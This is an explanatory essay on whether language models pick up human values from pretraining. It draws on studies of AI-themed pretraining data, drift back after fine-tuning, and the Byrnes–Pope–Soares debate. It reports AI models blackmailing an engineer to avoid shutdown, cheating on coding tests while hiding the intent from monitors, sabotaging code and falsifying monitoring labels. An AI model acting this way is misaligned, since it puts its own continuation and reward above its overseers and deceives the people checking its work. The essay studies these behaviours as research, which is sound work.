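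Later training can therefore shift an inherited leaning, at least in this case. A third family, built on the Chinese model Qwen, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 preferences. Two reward models from another team differed sharply after training on more than 630,000, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

The split begins in pretraining, but the two companies used different text and built their models differently, so it is not known which part of pretraining is responsible. Neither leaning is alarming, since a model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" as a one-word answer might treat people just as well as one with the opposite preference.

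### Stories about good and bad machines

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained on different pretraining text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model had ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most text about AI. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and lecture notes about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's added text and well in the other's.

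The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. The added documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

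| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios | Scenarios like the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | More than 9% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

All four models had the same post-training, and for the figures in the last column the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had read about good AI systems still led the one that had read ordinary text, but its lead shrank from 36 percentage points to 25. Its good behaviour had also extended to scenarios that the documents didn't cover, so it hadn't merely memorised the right answers.

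A model that guesses between two options will make the misaligned choice half the time. The 45% for ordinary web text may therefore mean that the model had learned little about how an AI assistant would act, rather than that it had learned bad intentions from human writing. The rise from 45% to 51% may be little more than a move to pure guessing, but the fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

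These results count against the middle form of the pretraining claim, that a model acts on human values by default. Web text is full of people who praise honesty and condemn betrayal, yet a model trained on 550 billion tokens of it chose betrayal almost half the time when the character was an AI. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered that rate, although it removed very little of what people have written about how to treat one another. A model can apparently learn what people value and still predict that an AI will act differently. Larger models might connect the two better, but Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to test this or to repeat the training runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

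The researchers were surprised that, after post-training, the model trained with added stories of bad AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target to correct. Such stories still carry a risk, because bad examples added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

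Good examples also worked when added late. The researchers trained one model on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, using a tenth as many. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout pretraining.

### Do models drift back?

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small body of text. This can undo what the model learned earlier, even when the new text is unrelated. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses much more data.

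Let *n*₁ be the amount of pretraining text and *n*₂ the amount of post-training text. Fine-tuning on something else pushes the model's predictions away from both. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the sizes of these two shifts, Ji and colleagues derive that, roughly,

*n*₁Δ₁ = *n*₂Δ₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the stiff spring less than the weak one. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training, and then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. By this formula, later fine-tuning would disturb what the models learned from the conversations about 140 times as much as what they learned earlier.

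Ji and colleagues report that fine-tuning quickly eroded the effects of post-training, and that the erosion slowed sharply once a model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data, which is evidence against the hope that scale will make post-training more durable.

The formula is less certain than the observation. It treats a model as a compressed summary of all its training data at once, but the data arrive in order. If only quantity mattered, Tice and colleagues should not have got nearly the full benefit from a few documents at the very end, and 100,000 preferences should not have closed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma.

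Putting a lesson into documents written like pretraining text does not make it permanent either. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, training on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion raised a model's score on a test of concern for animals to 77%, while training on questions and answers raised it to 40%. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

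Drifting back to pretrained behaviour would be reassuring only if that behaviour were good. Human text includes examples of both dishonest and highly moral people, and a model that returns to its pretrained behaviour recovers the ability to write like either.

### Answers, reasons and advice

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working as an office assistant might learn that an engineer planned to shut it down, and find information it could use to blackmail him. Claude sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and tried several remedies. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

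| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on near-copies of the test reduced misconduct surprisingly little. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more, even though the action in them was the same. The most efficient training examples were very different from the test. In them, a person asks for help with a situation where breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve something reasonable, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude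 rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, misconduct went back up to 19%.

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which is better evidence of internalisation than a good score on the original test. Anthropic had already found that such a score can be misleading. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation tests, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those tests.

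Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools for sending emails or running programs. When given such tools and a dramatic plot, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a story behaves. It behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, which is what we would expect if its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

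To test the idea, researchers started again from a pretrained model and added documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs before general chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The 65% rate is as informative as the fall, because the model trained on human text and ordinary chat without these documents was a long way from acting on human values by default.

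Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on documents might teach a model to recite its constitution perfectly without internalising it.

### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, in which post-training picks the Assistant out of a repertoire of characters, could explain why training on reasons and advice carries over to other behavior. Each training example makes the characters who would have acted that way more likely. An AI that only declines to blackmail someone could be decent, timid or afraid of getting caught, but one that gives wise advice about somebody else's dilemma is much more likely to be decent, and therefore not to blackmail anyone.

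The same reasoning would explain emergent misalignment, a stranger result in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Someone who secretly writes unsafe code for a customer is probably untrustworthy in other ways. If the training text makes clear that the customer asked for unsafe code, the code is not evidence that its writer is untrustworthy, and researchers have found that this kind of explanation can keep the bad behaviour from spreading.

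The theory is rather easy to adjust to fit different results. If good advice had failed to transfer to conduct, one could have said that the model had become the sort of character who gives good advice and ignores it. Some results also fit the theory badly. A model whose pretraining had made a good Assistant more likely should need more evidence before it turned into a bad one, but Tice and colleagues found that their good-AI documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation tests nearly ended its blackmail but did not fix its conduct in unfamiliar situations. If one character governed everything the model did, changing that character should have changed its behaviour there too.

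Even if the account is right, it supports the middle form less than it seems to. Pretraining would by default supply human-like characters, including villains. The developer would still have to work deliberately to get a good character, and the blackmail tests suggest that this work has to cover more than conversation.

### Cheating and sabotage

The strong form of the claim, that a model holds human values robustly as it grows more capable, needs evidence from capable models under pressure. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI provided some in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then penalised it whenever the reasoning it wrote before answering revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating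 but learned to hide its intention.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training penalised certain words and reduced them more effectively than it reduced the behaviour. The result is still outward compliance, and a developer who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

Models also misbehave in ways other than hidden cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems.

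A few lapses don't prove that a value is absent, as Kelman warned about people, and researchers designed the blackmail tests to provoke lapses. The cause is also unclear. Pretraining may never have given these models a firm concern for other people, or later rewards for finishing tasks may have weakened that concern. Either explanation counts against the strong form, because a model doesn't hold a value robustly if ordinary training for usefulness can erode it.

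## Whether evidence about human learners carries over to trained models

Training a model to be useful may gradually weaken its good conduct, much as adult life weakens some of what children learn at home. Whether the two processes are the same depends on why teaching fails in people.

If a campaign for selflessness fails because people are born caring most about their own children, a developer learns little from that failure, since a model has no children. If it fails because teachers can reward only what pupils do in front of them, a developer who rates a model's answers has much the same problem. If pupils learn the lesson but drop it later because selfish people get ahead, the developer should worry about what later training rewards.

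Successful teaching of human learners is also hard to interpret as evidence about trained models. Amish children may adopt their parents' modesty partly because they want their neighbours to think well of them, and a newly built model has no such desire for training to build on.

### Why lessons from home wear off

Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it ends up working like a brain. His *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* reconciles two ideas that can seem incompatible. One is that genes predict adult personality much better than parenting does, and the other is that people acquire their goals and preferences during their lives through reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever leads to reward. He explains why parents matter less than they expect by arguing, much as Pope did in answering Miller, that the reward comes from inside the brain and that people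 partly inherit their differences in what they find rewarding.

On this account, a boy who lives with his parents learns ways of thinking and acting that feel rewarding around them, and he learns what feels rewarding around his friends too. At 30 he is still learning, from his job and his marriage. Byrnes rejects the idea that people mostly learn their habits in childhood and then keep them for life. As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try other habits, including some that their parents hid from them or made unattractive, and keep the ones that suit them. He points out that American opinion on gay marriage changed within many people's lifetimes, which would be hard to explain if childhood lessons were permanent.

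Parents also control less of the reward than they imagine. Suppose a girl enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. The thought itself is pleasant every time she has it, which Byrnes suggests might be 3,000 times a day. Her parents praise her a few times a day. They may praise her for being good when she has misbehaved out of sight, and she may not even like praise. These numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows what kind of inborn reward could make defiance enjoyable.

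The theory fits the finding that religious observance falls once parents can no longer require it. It fits less well with the Germans who went to school in the 1930s and were still unusually antisemitic about sixty years later. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. In *Heritability*, he adds that an upbringing can make people aware of options they would otherwise never consider. A child raised in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because she knows what it is like. The same reasoning does not apply to dishonesty or vanity, which everyone eventually tries without a parent's help.

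Perhaps a prejudice lasts for a related reason. A man who never meets the people he despises has little occasion to discover that another view would suit him better. But a man who does unselfish work gives something up every day, so he has constant opportunities to find out that he would rather stop.

Byrnes's later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, gives other people a larger role. He proposes that the brain has an inborn "Approval Reward", which makes a person feel good when someone she is dealing with seems pleased. It also responds when she only imagines what that person would think, so she can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. In Kelman's terms, this would help turn compliance into internalisation.

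Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward signal would not have this effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he would expect the robot to want people to *notice* it following the rules, and to deceive people when deception worked better. The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is still hypothetical. If it exists, parents succeed in passing on their values partly because the child's brain already has this circuit.

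### A child and a model side by side

| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn drives | Hunger, play, probably a wish for approval | None at the start, though pretraining gives it leanings |
| What training reaches | Parents reward conduct and guess at thoughts | Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually by scoring its output |
| Material | Her own life, mostly among people she knows | A vast amount of text, mostly by and about strangers |
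| Freedom to leave | She can ignore a lesson, and eventually move out | It can't leave training, but it later works for people its developer has never met |
| Learning after instruction | Continues for life | Usually stops until someone trains the model again |

By her early teens, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. The small models in the experiment with stories about good and bad AI were trained on several thousand times as many. A parent's remark about honesty is about something the child has just done, whereas most of the training text about honesty concerns other people. A model therefore has far more evidence than a child about what people value, but much less experience of living with the consequences of its own actions.

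The last row of the table may change if future AI keeps learning on the job, as Byrnes (2023) expects in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He points out that a person who thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes comes away with a slightly different brain, while a language model can answer the same question without any change to its weights. He argues that even if employers could order a copy of any living expert, they would often prefer a bright generalist who could learn, because no existing expert would know about rural Florida's zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness all at once.

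If Byrnes is right, testing a model before release would be like testing someone who has just left school and assuming she will have the same values at 40. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on Byrnes's essay, thought this worry went too far. He argued that someone who had spent a year reading his mind and running experiments on him would still understand him after he read the morning paper. Byrnes replied that the relevant question is how much a mind's values can change over years.

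### What access to the inside makes possible

The 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, by Quintin Pope and AI researcher Nora Belrose, argues that developers have a great advantage over parents. In the passage Byrnes quotes, someone who could observe and modify everything in a child's brain could calculate which changes to the brain's connections would produce the behavior they wanted. Parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which work surprisingly well but sometimes backfire, as when a child rebels.

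Developers have much of the access that parents lack. They can use gradient descent to adjust every parameter in a model, choose what it reads, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose argued that a model couldn't easily keep a secret plan to kill people, because training would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for something more useful. They expected even superhuman AI to remain easier to control than people, and estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

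Byrnes argues that parents get too much credit for their children's kindness. He thinks children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives that make them want to fit in and imitate people they admire. Saying that adults shape children into kind people sounds almost as absurd to him as saying that adults shape them into people with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of crude methods with children is weak evidence about how well better methods would work on a learner without those drives.

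The comparison with the heart goes too far. Hearts develop the same way in every society, but the Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera raise children who treat strangers very differently. Inborn drives may explain why nearly all children learn to care about somebody, but much of what decides whom they care about comes from the people around them.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to Pope and Belrose's essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He argued that having a model's internal numbers is very different from understanding them. He accepted that researchers may eventually understand them, but he expects researchers to learn how to make models more capable before they learn how to make models safe. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay, and that direct optimisation gives a developer more control than rewards and punishments do, even if the developer doesn't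 understand how the model works inside.

Pope is right that a developer can raise a score without understanding how the model achieves it, but the developer may not be able to tell from the score which motive produced the good result. Sam Marks gave an example in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Suppose that throughout training, the approval button is pressed exactly when the person is happy. A model that cares about the person and a model that cares about the button would then receive the same rewards. Marks thought it was not obvious which of the two would result from training.

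In Byrnes's comparison with inborn reward, parents' praise is rare, may not feel rewarding and often rewards the wrong thing. Gradient descent largely solves the first two problems, because it can adjust a model millions of times and each adjustment changes the model directly. It doesn't solve the third, because if a model fools the person or program that scores it, training will strengthen the behaviour that fooled them. This happened when OpenAI's researchers penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning.

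Training would tend to remove a secret plan that lowered a model's score, but would be much less likely to remove one that didn't affect the score. Byrnes notes that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replies that nobody should expect the human reward system to erase every such desire, and that developers can do things to a model that nobody can do to a person, such as stopping its reasoning midway or restoring an earlier version.

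Soares also compared training with natural selection, which did not stop people from inventing contraception. Pope rejects the comparison. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argues that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole system directly. This difference makes contraception a poor basis for predicting what a model will do, although a model trained directly toward the wrong thing would still learn it.

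Much of Byrnes's case concerns a future kind of AI that learns continuously, as a brain does. If AI continues to work like current language models, he finds some optimistic and some pessimistic accounts plausible, and he leaves that debate to others. Belrose says her argument covers nearly any system that developers train by adjusting its internals, including one that keeps learning, because developers can watch how it learns in different environments before release.

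### Reward training as leaving home

Once a model has learned to behave like an assistant, developers often set it a long series of tasks, such as programming problems, and reward it for completing them. This resembles leaving home as Byrnes describes it, because the rewards change after the model has formed its habits. A model that has learned to admit when it is stuck may keep the habit if graders reward candour, but will tend to lose it if they reward only finished programs.

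An important difference between human learners and trained models is where their rewards come from. A young woman who leaves home still has her inborn rewards, and may drop her parents' habits because they never suited her. Her parents also can't decide what her employers will pay for. In task training, the developer sets the rewards, and can reward honest work while withholding reward from a program that only appears to function. Later training therefore doesn't have to erode earlier lessons, although it probably will if developers reward only what is easy to score.

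Young people who leave home are also supervised less. For a model, supervision drops mainly after release, when it works for strangers in situations that nobody tested. A young person usually encounters new rewards and less oversight together, but a model can encounter them at different times. A developer who checks conduct only at the end of training can miss problems that appear when nobody is scoring the model.

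Byrnes worries about people who decide that language models are fairly safe and then make them more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world. The reasons for thinking the original model was safe may not apply to the new one. Evidence about pretraining is likewise less informative about a model the more its behavior comes from later rewards.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that caregivers have always had to raise independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Each generation faces a slightly different world, so children need both their elders' wisdom and a protected place to experiment. By this standard, a daughter who rejects her parents' ideas about women's work may show that they raised her well. Gopnik suggests that if people ever build truly autonomous AI, they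 will have to care for it and help it form its own goals.

Evidence about how children learn values is a better guide to good parenting than to making AI safe. Children gain power slowly, and they depend on other people while they work out which values to keep. A widely used model that revised its values could change its conduct in millions of conversations at once. Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough. Yudkowsky's detached lever argument also applies here.

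### Can a model copy the result without the cause?

People get their drives from their genes and many of their customs from those around them, but human text records the results of both. A model can read about a mother's love for her baby and about table manners in the same novel. The distinction between genetic and environmental influences, which twin studies try to draw, therefore matters less for a model. Even if a trait is innate in people, a model may be able to learn the resulting behaviour from text.

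Optimists conclude that a learner can copy what human nature produces without having that nature itself. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* applies this idea to the worst case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A sufficiently good imitator of humans would therefore be very unlikely to take control and then let everyone die. The argument is strong for a faithful copy in familiar circumstances. It is weaker if later training changes the copy, or if the copy gains powers that no person has ever had and so has no human conduct to imitate.

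Sceptics reply that imitating a trait is different from having it, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of an actor playing a drunk. The actor can drive home safely after the show because he was sober all along and has his own reasons for wanting to get home. The comparison is worrying if a model also has goals apart from the character it plays. If the model is only the character, there is no separate actor to behave differently when the performance ends. Researchers don't yet know which is closer to the truth.

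Some human traits are lost when a model copies people. A child says "I'm hungry" when her own stomach is empty, while a model trained only to predict text writes it where a person in the text would probably say it. Kindness is easier to copy because it responds to someone else's needs, and a model can often tell what those are from what the person writes.

A deeper difference, according to Byrnes, is that people copy others because they want to, while a pretrained model outputs whatever it predicts will come next, with no desire required. Sotala thinks much of what people do also follows from a prediction, namely their picture of how someone like them would behave. He thinks this is why therapy can help a person who has always thought of himself as lazy. If so, copying a character may be closer to how people come to hold their values than the comparison with an actor implies.

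The difference between having the source of a behavior and copying its results matters most when there is nothing to copy. Starting in the late 1970s, deaf children in new Nicaraguan schools developed a sign language with a grammar that nobody had taught them, much as other children have created creoles. A model that had copied only the results of human kindness might have nothing comparable to draw on in a situation unlike anything in its training.

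Soares gives a different reason why a good copy might go wrong. An AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann might reason well enough to notice that it isn't human, and then ask what it really wants before agreeing to help the humans who built it. Von Neumann's habits of thought would then serve motives that weren't his. But this assumes that the AI has such motives. If everything that guides it came from von Neumann's thoughts, it might examine itself and find values much like his.

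Good behaviour in ordinary situations can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, warns that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Byrnes accepts in *6 reasons* that language models often behave as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned from people who have it. He expects AI built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers deliberately put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. He says he doesn't know whether the resemblance will last as language models grow more powerful.

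### How much the Soviet failure adds

The failure to create a New Soviet Man can't do much to identify the cause, because more than one explanation predicts it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that inborn drives or poor teaching is the main obstacle to making people selfless. Suppose too that the project had a 90% chance of failing if the obstacle was inborn drives, and an 80% chance if it was poor teaching. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. After the failure, the probability that inborn drives were the main obstacle is

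(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The failure raises a probability of 50% to about 53%. Reaching 90% would take 19 independent failures, each equally strong as evidence, but communist states copied one another's methods, so their failures were not fully independent.

Suppose someone thinks Soviet efforts to teach new values were equally likely to have failed because of inborn drives or because of poor teaching. They give a model a 40% chance of resisting its developers' lessons if inborn drives were the cause, because a model lacks those drives, and a 60% chance if poor teaching was, because developers might make similar mistakes. Their overall estimate is therefore 50%. If the Soviet evidence raises the probability of the inborn-drives explanation to about 53%, that estimate falls only to about 49.4%. Someone who expected models to have stubborn drives of their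 own would choose different numbers, but those would have to come from evidence about models.

A finding is more useful when the rival explanations predict different results. For example, a generation might have excellent teachers and live where generosity was rewarded, but still go back to putting itself first. If this had a 70% chance of happening when inborn drives were the obstacle and a 20% chance when poor teaching was, seeing it would raise the probability that inborn drives were the obstacle from 50% to 78%. The kibbutz children's houses come closer to such a test than the Soviet Union does, because they closed in both rich and poor communities.

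Experiments on models could be even more informative. Researchers could compare values that are equally common in a model's training text, some of which probably depend on inborn drives in people and some of which are mainly cultural. If learning from human text is enough to acquire both kinds, a model should hold them about equally firmly under pressure. If the first kind also depends on having the inborn drives, the model should abandon those values first.

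Researchers could test the comparison with leaving home by giving identical models the same tasks and rewarding some only for success and others for honesty as well. If honesty declined only in the first group, the rewards would be the likely cause, and developers could correct them. If it declined in both, they would have to look for another cause. Marks's example suggests another test, in which the approval button no longer correlates with the person's happiness.

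The most informative test would put a model in a situation with no human precedent, such as having a real chance to escape its developers' control, without the model knowing it was a test. Developers can't safely offer a real chance, so they have to simulate one. Soares doubts this will work for long, because he thinks a capable AI will have many ways to tell a simulation from the real world.
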